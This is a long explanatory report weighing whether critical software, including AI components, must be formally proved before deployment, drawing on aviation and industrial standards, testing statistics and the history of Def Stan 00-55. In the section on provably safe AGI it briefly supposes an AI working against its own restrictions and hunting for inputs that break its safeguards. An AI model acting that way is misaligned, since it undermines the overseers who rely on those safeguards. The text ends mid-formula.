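# Must critical software be formally verified before it is deployed?

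## What formal verification is and where rules ask for it

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification, a written description of what the program must and must not do. The proof applies to every case the specification covers, and a computer checks each step. Work on formal verification began in the 1960s, and makers of aircraft, railway equipment and computer chips now use it on selected parts of their products. Most software has no such proof, including most critical software, meaning software whose failure can kill or injure people or do large damage that is hard to reverse. Engineers review this software, test it on many inputs, fix the faults they find and release it.

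Engineers have disagreed for decades about whether that is good enough. The question has come up again because companies now propose to use AI components, the parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, for tasks that people used to do.

### The argument from present practice

One popular argument holds that proof cannot be a condition of deployment. In steps:

1. People write critical software, and people check it by review and testing.
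2. Some of it fails in use anyway.
3. Society knows this and deploys the software regardless.
4. So proof is not a condition of deploying critical software.
5. An AI component that takes over a person's task should face the same rule, so proof is not a condition there either.

The first three steps are true. Step 4 adds little to step 3 if it only describes what happens. If it is a claim about what ought to happen, it doesn't follow from the first three steps alone, because someone who favours mandatory proof can accept those steps as a criticism of current practice. To reach that claim, the argument relies on three unstated premises.

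The first is that present failure rates are acceptable, which depends heavily on the industry. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, knew of no deaths attributed to wrongly implemented software requirements in aircraft since 1992, when the certification guidance then in force appeared. This leaves out deaths caused by software that correctly implemented a bad requirement. Other fields look worse. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, list the failure of London's ambulance dispatch in 1992, with an estimated 20 to 30 casualties, and a routing fault at the telephone company Orange in 2021 that cut off French emergency numbers for seven hours and indirectly caused five deaths. They also cite an estimate that software failures cost the United States $1.56 trillion in 2022, but that figure is too broad to show much about critical software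 in particular. Aviation's record is good evidence for the methods used in aviation, but it doesn't show that software in other industries, such as telephone networks, is safe enough.

The second premise is that new systems resemble old ones. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) disputes this for cars. It argues that the established safety standard, ISO 26262, assumes software gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and that machine learning does not. This is not quite right, since a trained network with frozen weights will usually give the same outputs too. The article argues more convincingly that no engineer wrote the rules such a network follows, so a reviewer has no source code to read in the ordinary sense. That matters for step 1 of the argument, which relies on people being able to check the software.

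Cost also matters, because if nothing better than testing is affordable, deploying tested software is the best anyone can do. It was long safe to assume that nothing better was affordable, but that assumption is now less safe. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic, working with the verification firm Theorem, used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This is a trade-press account of a company's own result, and proving security properties falls well short of proving full correctness. Still, any argument based on cost has to reflect what proof costs now.

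### Specifications, tests and proofs

Wayne (2019), in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, distinguishes formal specification, the study of how to write precise, unambiguous descriptions, from formal verification, the study of how to prove code or abstract designs correct. The difference between code and designs matters because a proof about a design does not show that the programmers built that design.

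Specifications vary enormously in ambition. John Regehr's *How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing?* gives a range from the generic requirement that a program never follow a null pointer (a memory address that leads nowhere) to Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being, which refers to things outside the computer and which nobody knows how to verify. The specification for a single function is usually a contract, with a precondition that the inputs must satisfy and a postcondition that the result must satisfy. For a search function, the precondition might be that the list is sorted, and the postcondition that the function returns a position holding the wanted item or correctly reports that the item is absent.

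Testing means running the software on chosen or random inputs and checking the results. Fuzzing is a large-scale form of testing in which a tool generates very many inputs, often malformed ones, and checks for crashes. Both have the considerable advantage of running the real program on a real machine, but neither comes close to covering every case. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible input pairs, and a machine running a billion tests per second would need about 585 years to try them all. Regehr points out that testing every possible behaviour would itself be a kind of proof, but is feasible only in very narrow circumstances.

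A proof covers all the possible inputs together, however many there are. DO-333, an aviation document on formal methods, sorts the techniques into three families.

**Theorem proving** uses logical deduction from the contract and the program's text. The difficult part is usually a loop, since nobody knows in advance how many times it will run. The engineer supplies an invariant, a statement that holds before every pass through the loop. For a search that keeps narrowing the range between two positions, `low` and `high`, the invariant is roughly "if the item is in the list, it lies between `low` and `high`". The proof must then show that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it yields the postcondition when the loop stops. A tool does much of the deduction and checks all of it.

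In **model checking**, an engineer writes a model of the system and a property it must never violate, and a tool searches the states the model can reach for a violation. The method suits systems in which many machines exchange messages in unpredictable order. Amazon's engineers used it, with the specification language TLA+, on designs for DynamoDB, the company's database service. Bernardi and colleagues cite the engineers' report that it found a fault that design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed. Its weakness is that the number of states can grow so large that the tool never finishes.

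**Abstract interpretation** is a form of static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The tool tracks approximations instead of exact values, such as the range within which a variable must lie, and checks whether anything in that range could cause a particular kind of error. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, requires in its definition that the analysis be sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it does not. Soundness leads to false alarms, because the approximated range may include values that never occur in practice. If the analysis finishes without an alarm, it has proved that the program is free of one class of error, such as division by zero, but the program may still compute the wrong answer.

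Engineers combine these families of methods. Moy and Ledinot report that the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation used abstract interpretation to prove about 85 percent of the internal assertions in flight-control code for business jets, and theorem proving to deal with the rest.

Each of these methods relies on things it does not prove, together called the trusted base. Regehr gives the example of a robot whose software provably obeys Asimov's laws. The proof no longer protects anyone if the compiler or processor is faulty, or if the robot's camera cannot recognise people. He therefore sets four conditions for letting proof replace testing, and few projects meet all of them. The proof tool and the specification must be trustworthy, the specification must capture every property of interest, and the unverified layers, such as the compiler and the operating system, must be trustworthy too.

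### The midpoint of a binary search

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. For decades, programmers computed the midpoint in the obvious way, as `(low + high) / 2`.

*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes an overflow bug in binary search code that finds the midpoint by adding `low` and `high` and halving the sum. In a search for the last of 1.5 billion elements, the first midpoint is position 749,999,999. The item lies above it, so `low` becomes 750,000,000 while `high` stays at 1,499,999,999. Their sum is 2,249,999,999, but a 32-bit signed integer can hold at most 2,147,483,647, so the sum wraps round to −2,044,967,297. The computer halves that and tries to read an element at a negative position. In Java the program stops with an error, while in C the result is unpredictable.

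Jon Bentley's binary search algorithm can fail on lists of about a billion elements or more. He had proved his version correct and tested it, but he published it in *Programming Pearls* in the 1980s, when lists that long were impractical. Joshua Bloch wrote the same faulty line into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

The tests passed because no available machine could hold a list long enough to trigger the error. Bentley's proof missed the error because it assumed that the line sets the midpoint to the average of the two positions, rounded down. That is true of mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but not of the machine's integers. His reasoning, a textbook argument on paper, was sound for an idealised computer. A proof tool that used the language's real rules for arithmetic would have required a proof that the sum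 fits, which is impossible to give. Abstract interpretation would have raised an alarm on the same line, because each number may be as large as 2,147,483,647, the largest value the integer type can hold, so their sum may not fit.

*A survey of binary search* notes that programmers have since argued over where the fault lies, some blaming the algorithm and others the integer type. In this report's terms, the trusted base wrongly included the assumption that integers are unbounded. Bernardi and colleagues show a similar problem with a short factorial function written almost identically in Haskell and OCaml. For the factorial of 30, Haskell returns the correct 33-digit number, while OCaml, whose ordinary integers are bounded, returns an incorrect 18-digit number.

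One safe repair is `low + ((high - low) / 2)`, which never forms the large sum. For C, Bloch first suggested a different formula, which he corrected in 2008 after a reader pointed out that it still added two signed numbers. The C standard leaves the result of that addition undefined if it overflows. Bloch concluded that even a program proved correct must be tested, though testing had missed this bug for just as long.

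### What the rules ask

A standard can require formal verification, recommend it, or accept it as evidence if a developer offers it. No major standard treats it as a simple choice between proof and no proof, and commentators often confuse these three positions.

Aviation has the most demanding target, a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for each potentially catastrophic failure. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) reconstructs this figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten subsystems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, each of the hundred must be about that improbable for none to happen in the life of the fleet. Testers cannot measure failures this rare. Random testing that mirrors real use works down to about one failure in 10,000, and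 the paper cites a calculation that testing to the aviation target could take 114,000 years.

The guidance for aircraft software, DO-178C, therefore concentrates on how developers work. It grades software by the harm a failure could do and sets more objectives at the higher levels. The previous edition, DO-178B, set 28 objectives at Level D, rising to 66 at Level A, the level for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Rushby finds the link between the objectives and actual failure rates obscure. For example, it is not clear why the eight objectives that Level B adds to Level C should cut the probability of failure from one in 100,000 to one in ten million.

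DO-178C does not require formal evidence, even for the most critical code. Developers apply its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, only if they choose to use those methods. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), as DO-333 is titled, limits its scope to changes in the objectives "when formal methods are used". Aerospace Testing International's description of DO-333 as "the pinnacle of verification standards" could therefore mislead readers. DO-178C is itself optional in the US, where the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) presents it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* recognises the same set of documents. A slide from the talk *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement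 for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) includes a comment from the drafting period, whose writer did not want to recommend formal methods but needed to know how to deal with them if a project used them.

Aviation authorities accept proof in place of some testing. Before DO-333, Airbus had replaced some tests of individual functions with proof, which it calls unit proof, for parts of the A380 and other aircraft, after working to persuade the certification authorities. An engineer writes the requirements for a function as a contract, a separate step produces the C code, and a proof tool tries to show that the code meets the contract. DO-333 provides standard guidance for this practice. Developers must normally show that their tests have exercised the structure of the code. If they use proof instead, they must justify every assumption behind it, show that the requirements specify an output for every input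 condition, and rule out both unintended data flows and code that matches no requirement. Airbus still tests the assembled software, including its timing and its behaviour on the hardware.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics in industry, goes a step further and recommends techniques for each safety level. Its 2010 edition grades them on a scale that includes "recommended" and "highly recommended", according to the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), a specification that supplements the standard. The lecture slide *Safety Standards' Recomendations*, which covers an early draft of the standard, lists formal proofs as highly recommended only at the top level. Even highly recommended techniques are not mandatory. Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended*,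 which concerns the part on hardware, says a manufacturer may skip one if it records its reasons.

The term "formal methods" is also broad. The IEC applies it to any mathematical and logical techniques for specifying, assessing, designing or verifying software. A team could write a formal specification, derive its tests from that, prove nothing, and fairly claim to have used formal methods. The 2024 specification is more precise, naming points in development at which a proof is possible and the properties each technique can assure. It also states that the methods recommended in 2010 do not rule out run-time failures, though current techniques can exclude many types of them. A third edition of the software part had reached the formal approval stage in June 2026. The IEC says this edition clarifies the requirements on formal methods and refers to the 2024 document.

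The railway standard EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and keeps its approach of grading techniques by safety level. EN 50128 highly recommended formal proof at the two highest levels, as one option within several approved combinations. ISO 26262, for cars, only recommends formal verification at its higher integrity levels. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, comes closest to a requirement, because its top level, EAL7, requires a formally verified design. EAL7 binds only vendors who seek it or whose customers demand it, and it relies largely on testing and review for the code itself. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers far more products but does not prescribe formal verification. It requires manufacturers to assess risks, test regularly and repair vulnerabilities, and they can use a proof as evidence.

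Automated vehicles have their own rules, and regulators are still developing guidance for AI in aviation, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. Conventional safety rules generally do not require proof. The notable exception is a British defence standard from the 1990s.

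## The case for requiring proof before deployment

The best argument for a rule like the British one comes from the statistics of testing. If no test can run long enough to confirm the failure rates that aviation and some other industries claim, those claims need other evidence. People who favour mandatory proof think only reasoning about the program itself can provide it.

### How long a test would have to run

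Software does not wear out, but it can still have a failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explain that a program is either right or wrong about a given input, and that its failures look random only because the outside world supplies the inputs unpredictably. They assume that each input has the same small chance p of causing a failure. If the system handles K inputs an hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to e^(−λt), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

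By that formula, a program whose true failure rate is r per hour or worse has at most an e^(−rt) chance of running for t hours without a failure. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below r, a tester must run the program long enough to bring that chance down to 5 percent. Setting e^(−rt) = 0.05 gives rt = ln 20, which is about 3, so t is about 3/r. Showing that a program meets the aviation target of one failure per billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

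| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Three billion hours is 300 times as long as the whole fleet in Rushby's example ever spends in the air. The figures also assume that the test inputs occur in the same proportions as in real use, that the testers judge every output correctly, and that the program never fails during testing. A single failure raises the requirement from 3/r to about 4.7/r, provided the engineers leave the program alone. If they repair it, they have a new program, and the repair may have introduced a new fault.

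Butler and Finelli get larger numbers because they use a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure at that rate would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or about 114,000 years with ten, the figure Rushby cites. Butler and Finelli doubt that budgets often allow more than ten copies.

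Butler and Finelli also checked whether reliability growth models could shorten testing. These models estimate a program's current failure rate from the pattern of past failures and repairs. In one of six programs from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended each program's trend down to their target failure rate and calculated how long the last fault before that point would take to appear. The results ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, assuming the trend continues far beyond any data.

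Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the returns from debugging shrink. Engineers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. The paper cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program could contain several such faults and still pass a year of continuous testing.

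Testing is more practical for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day, and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the required testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3. They consider this optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and it doesn't help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and agreed that cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible. They say the main doubt with such long tests becomes whether the simulator and the program that judges the outputs are correct. Reliability targets have meanwhile become stricter, from a failure probability of one in ten million demands for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell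 B reactor to one in a billion for the later UK EPR design.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top safety level, although another part of the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini also ask how much longer a program is likely to run without failing if it has already run for t₀ hours without a failure. They answer with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in.

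Suppose the observer knows nothing beforehand and treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, high rates have become implausible, and the observer's belief about λ follows the curve t₀·e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival chance e^(−λt) over that curve gives the probability of another t hours without failure:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

With no prior knowledge of a program's reliability, a period of failure-free operation gives only an even chance of another period of the same length. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, a 99 percent chance of another ten, and about one chance in a million of another billion. An observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

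Total ignorance is a harsh assumption, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that people can quibble with it, but they argue that quibbles will not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In their example, someone who can test software for only a thousand hours, but wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failing, must have held roughly that belief before the test began.

Such a belief would most obviously come from using a development method that has worked before, but past success is also weak evidence. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. People who would deploy tested software without proof reply that engineers can have better grounds than this for believing a program fault-free.

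### Writing the program several times

Hardware engineers have a standard method for getting high reliability from ordinary parts: installing several and using the majority output. N-version programming applies this method to software. Separate teams write the same program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output.

If the versions fail independently, the voted system fails far less often than any single version. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail on one input in a million and run once a second. The voted system fails only when at least two versions fail together, which happens on about 3p² of the inputs, or roughly once in 100 million hours. Without independence, this calculation no longer holds, and the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

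In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

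Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight versions failed together on two of the cases. Versions from different universities also failed on the same cases, so a common teacher does not explain the shared failures.

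Many programmers might make some of the same mistakes. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of them. The points are in line if that angle is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Littlewood and Strigini explain more generally that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, and another version is more likely to fail on it too. This can happen even when the programmers never communicate.

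Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result. The programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines and all solved the same problem. Most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees, though the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several shared faults. They concluded only that voting may improve reliability less than the independence calculation predicts.

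Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Of 69 programs, written with five agent tools in three programming languages, 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million cases, two or more of these 48 failed together 429 times, against 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the possible groups, 68 percent never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs.

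The groups that did fail, however, averaged about 416 failures, and the worst had 419. Most of these failures occurred because many programs computed the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, which can be different. Voting removed the unusual faults but not this common one. The old objection to the method was that extra versions were expensive. AI has made them cheap, but they still fail on the same inputs.

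Butler and Finelli show why more testing could not establish that a particular set of versions is independent enough. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failures, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

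### The rise and fall of Defence Standard 00-55

The British Ministry of Defence tried to require proof. In April 1989 a defence minister told Parliament that the ministry preferred existing international standards but had begun its own because it had found none adequate for safety-related software in defence equipment (Hansard, *HC Deb 28 April 1989 vol 151 cc683-4W*, 1989). Earlier that month he had said that consultation would determine how far formal methods would be mandatory (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 April 1989 vol 150 cc517-8W*, 1989).

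The draft came out later that year, and the interim standard, 00-55, followed on 5 April 1991. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment Part 1* (1991), it applied to all software in defence equipment designated as safety critical. It called for a formal specification of what the software must do, formal proof about both the specification and the code, static analysis, and testing. The guidance volume, the Ministry of Defence's *The Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991), dealt with the design team and the verification team separately. 00-55 covered software development and left the safety of the whole system to other rules. Work on a companion standard for hazard analysis, 00-56, began because 00-55 needed a context, according to *Safety Management* (1991).

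*Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* (Bradley, 1993) describes the interim standard as mandating formal methods across a large and influential part of British industry. This was welcome news to the paper's audience, users of the specification language Z. But *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) records that the 1989 draft was controversial, mainly because of the integral role it gave to formal methods. Its demands on testing were also ambitious. In *Testing* (1991), Ould, who worked at the British software company Praxis, compared them with what was then possible and challenged the makers of methods and tools to improve the situation.

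SHOLIS, a shipboard computer that advises crews on whether helicopters can operate safely, was the first project that tried to meet every requirement of the interim standard. So at least one supplier thought the standard was workable for a system of limited size.

The second issue of the Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55*, published on 1 August 1997, widened the standard's scope from "safety critical" to "safety related" software and changed its title to match. It still required formal specification and design, static analysis and testing, but developers of less critical software could omit some of this work if they justified doing so. In 2004 a new issue of Def Stan 00-56 replaced it. The ministry stopped prescribing methods and instead asked contractors for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The ministry later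 reused the number 00-55 for a standard on programmable components, which no longer mandated proof.

The ministry may have dropped the requirement partly because it no longer needed its own standard. In 1989 it said it had written one because no suitable international standard existed, and by 2004 IEC 61508 had been in print for several years. Certification was also moving towards goals and evidence, on the view that following a list of practices doesn't show that a particular product is safe. The ministry dropped its other prescribed methods along with formal ones, so the history is weak evidence that proof itself failed. Still, a large customer with the power to require proof stopped requiring it after 13 years.

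### Proof as a condition for powerful AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, revived the demand in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argue that the builders of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, should make it provably satisfy requirements that humans have written.

The main premise behind requiring proof is that no intelligence, however great, can do what is mathematically impossible. A sufficiently capable AI might find a way round a safeguard that its designers had merely failed to break, but it could not violate a proved property as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. People could therefore let an AI they do not trust write both a program and its proof, and rely only on a small checker that they understand.

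Nobody writes the rules a neural network follows, so Tegmark and Omohundro hope to use AI to work out what a trained network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a tool can verify. This would draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks. They also propose hardware that runs code only if it comes with the required proof. They expect all this to become feasible soon, and they call it the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI.

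In one respect this case is stronger than the one from aviation. The 3/r bound assumes that inputs in service arrive in the same proportions as in the test, but a hostile user, or an AI working against its own restrictions, looks for inputs that cause a failure. A fault that ordinary use would trigger once in 5,000 years could then cause harm on the first day. No failure rate measured by random testing protects against that, whereas a proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones.

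### Whether a duty to prove follows

Testing cannot support the strongest claims about reliability, but this does not show that proof can, and Butler and Finelli do not say that it can. In their view, experiments can compare formal verification with redundant versions of the software only at low or moderate reliability. Anyone choosing between them for a life-critical system has to extrapolate or rely on reasoning that no experiment supports.

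Proof avoids the testing bound because it does not depend on running time. But it applies to a formal description of the system, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that the description may not match the real system and that the proof itself may contain errors. If someone found an error, the failure rate would still be unknown and could be anything from very high to very low. Deriving a figure such as one failure in a billion hours from an accepted proof requires an estimate of how often accepted proofs are misleading. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Without such data, their formula for development methods applies to proof as well, and a short run of successes supports only a modest claim.

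A separate problem is that proof may not be available. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of none that yet qualified. The tools have improved greatly since then. Even so, Johnson and Butler consider formal mathematical validation tractable only if engineers design the system with it in mind, although they hold in *Design for Validation* that life-critical systems demand it. A rule requiring proof would therefore work partly by making engineers build simpler systems. That is probably good for safety, though users would lose some functions they want.

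Regulators can respond to the testing bound in other ways. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. A regulator can also openly accept a higher risk, which Littlewood and Strigini regard as a socio-political rather than a technical decision, or refuse to allow the system. Some people have used their arithmetic to defend the existing aviation guidance, arguing that it is right not to require a demonstration nobody can give.

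Requiring proof is reasonable for a small component when lives depend on it and people can state its requirements exactly, because the remaining gaps are narrow enough. General-purpose AI is a much harder case. Tegmark and Omohundro's guarantee is only as good as the requirements humans write, and nobody has a formal definition of harm to people that would cover everything such a system might do. Researchers working on Guaranteed Safe AI have since tried to fill that gap with explicit models of the world. Until someone succeeds, Tegmark and Omohundro's argument supports keeping such systems out of use at least as much as it supports deploying them with proofs.

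## The case for deploying software that is tested but not proved

Some of the best evidence against mandatory proof comes from Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who spent his academic career on proof. In 1969 he published a set of logical rules for showing that a program meets its specification. He expected testing to become less and less effective at finding faults as programs grew. In *Retrospective* (2009), he called this "one thing I got spectacularly wrong." He had already tried to explain why the feared crisis never came, in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996).

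### How software became reliable

The old prediction was based on the number of faults in delivered software. Hoare put this at one to ten per thousand lines for professionally written programs, so ten million lines would contain 10,000 to 100,000 faults, any of which could in principle upset the whole system. Yet by 1996 telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code, which their makers changed thousands of times a year, and the service had become more reliable. Hoare had to explain why the faults did so little damage.

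Part of his answer is review. Experienced engineers go through the specification before anyone writes code, when catching a single fault can justify the whole effort. Designers then have to persuade colleagues that each stage is right, or redo the work.

Hoare accepts that tests can reveal faults but never show that none are left. In reply, he draws an analogy with manufacturing, where engineers respond to a failed test by looking for the cause in the production line as well as in the faulty item. In software, the production line is mostly people, and programmers whose code keeps failing tests move to easier work or leave the profession. When a program passes severe tests at the first attempt, the result is therefore evidence about the team and its methods. Butler and Finelli's calculations leave this evidence out because they include only the hours the software has run.

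Debugging software in use also works better than one might expect. People use even general-purpose programs in highly stereotyped ways, so programmers soon fix the faults in the code that is used most. The faults that still turn up in a mature system are typically as rare as the once-in-5,000-years ones that Littlewood and Strigini cited. Hoare estimates that if users find a hundred of these a year, the program contains about half a million, and that repairing each one as it appears would take a thousand years to cut the error rate by a fifth. He thinks supplier and customer are both better off leaving them alone. Faults this rare seldom matter as long as people keep using the program in the same way.

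Engineers also design programs to tolerate faults. They check even inputs that should never be wrong, put a time limit on every exchange with another program, and arrange for the system to restart quickly from a recent valid state. Telephone exchanges run audit programs that scan the system's tables and reset suspicious entries. Hoare reports that such audits have lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. The method occasionally loses a call, and he would not recommend it for air traffic control.

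The "without proof" in Hoare's title is only partly true. Strict type-checking, in which a compiler rejects any program that might put the wrong kind of value in a variable, owes much to research on proof, and it proves a small theorem about every program the compiler accepts. Hoare also wanted formal methods for the parts of large systems where tests can miss timing faults for years, such as the code that stops two processes from changing the same data at once. By 2009 he thought his basic mistake had been to treat proof and testing as rivals. His views support the case against requiring proof everywhere, but they are weak grounds for rejecting its use.

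When Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, returned to Hoare's question two decades later, systems had become far larger and it still stood.

### Deaths and crashes

Hoare backed his argument with the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's count of deaths, published in 1994 as *Computer-related accidental death*. In Hoare's retelling, software errors accounted for only ten or so of several thousand deaths that came from dependence on computers, and most of those ten followed wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment. Even if "several thousand" means only 2,000, that is half of one percent. But software could have contributed to the other deaths too, since a program can meet its specification and still mislead its operator. A Korean-language summary of the paper by the blogger yabrielus (2018) lists human-computer interaction as a separate category, with medical, military and aviation cases.

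Airliners have the best record with software that is tested but not proved. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), Rushby wrote that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), the avionics engineer Dewi Daniels made the same claim for a world fleet of more than 22,000 jets and called the result comforting and surprising.

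By 2020 he had narrowed the claim, as Moy and Ledinot did, to software that broke its requirements. In a mailing-list post, *Correctness by Construction*, Daniels added that several fatal accidents had happened when software correctly followed unsafe requirements. They include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people according to *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020). Another contributor to *Correctness by Construction* blamed aerospace engineers for getting the system requirements wrong and not noticing in rig or flight tests, and recalled that a joint review by aviation authorities had found in October 2019 that the regulations needed fixing.

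So the record supports the claim that review and testing are good at making aircraft code match its requirements, but it doesn't show that the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours has been met. In his slides *Explaining Certification*, Rushby concludes that the Airbus A320 family's 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure support a rate of about one in 100 million hours. Newer software has been involved in one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents in far fewer than a billion flight hours, and Rushby thinks its overall failure rate may be one in ten million hours or worse.

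### How aircraft software earns approval

Under DO-178C and its predecessors, engineers must link every system requirement to the software requirements that implement it, and those to the code and the tests. This traceability lets engineers find requirements that nobody implemented and code that has no purpose. At the higher levels, people outside the development team do some of the reviews.

Structural coverage is a check on the tests. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. Suppose a program opens a valve when a pump is on and at least one of two tanks is low. At Level B the tests need only make this decision come out both ways, which takes two tests. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, in which the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Four of the eight possible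 combinations are enough:

| Pump on | Tank 1 low | Tank 2 low | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Opens |
| No | Yes | No | Stays shut |
| Yes | No | No | Stays shut |
| Yes | No | Yes | Opens |

The first two rows differ only in the pump, the first and third only in tank 1, and the last two only in tank 2.

In 2009, Rushby questioned the link between some objectives and failure rates. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) puzzled him most, because tests that measure reliability must sample real use, and coverage tests don't. The limited data available don't settle the matter. Daniels cites a study of avionics software by Andy German, who compared Level B code with Level A code, for which MC/DC is required, and found no significant difference in the anomalies that static analysis detected.

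MC/DC may do more than measure test coverage. Rushby points out that tests written from the requirements can cover every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. Trying to achieve this coverage also exposes code that no such test can reach, so engineers can remove it before it does something unexpected. A regulator who let developers replace these tests with a proof could lose the detailed requirements and the check for unreachable code without noticing, unless the rules for the proof required them separately, as DO-333 is intended to do.

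Some of the safety probably comes from outside the guidance. Rushby mentions careful accident investigation, a small number of experienced suppliers, and close supervision by Boeing and Airbus. In the United States, much of the oversight is done by company employees approved by the FAA, who know their own systems well. Rushby says nobody knows exactly how well the guidance works, or why. Daniels concludes that anyone who cuts an objective to save money might be cutting one that matters.

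### The chance that a program has no fault

A statistical argument offers one explanation. Aviation's reviews and tests are meant to show that software is correct, while its safety targets are about how often software fails. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, connect the two through p, the probability that a program contains no fault that could cause a dangerous failure. A program without such a fault never fails dangerously, however long it runs. If a faulty program fails on each use with probability q, the chance of surviving n uses is

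p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

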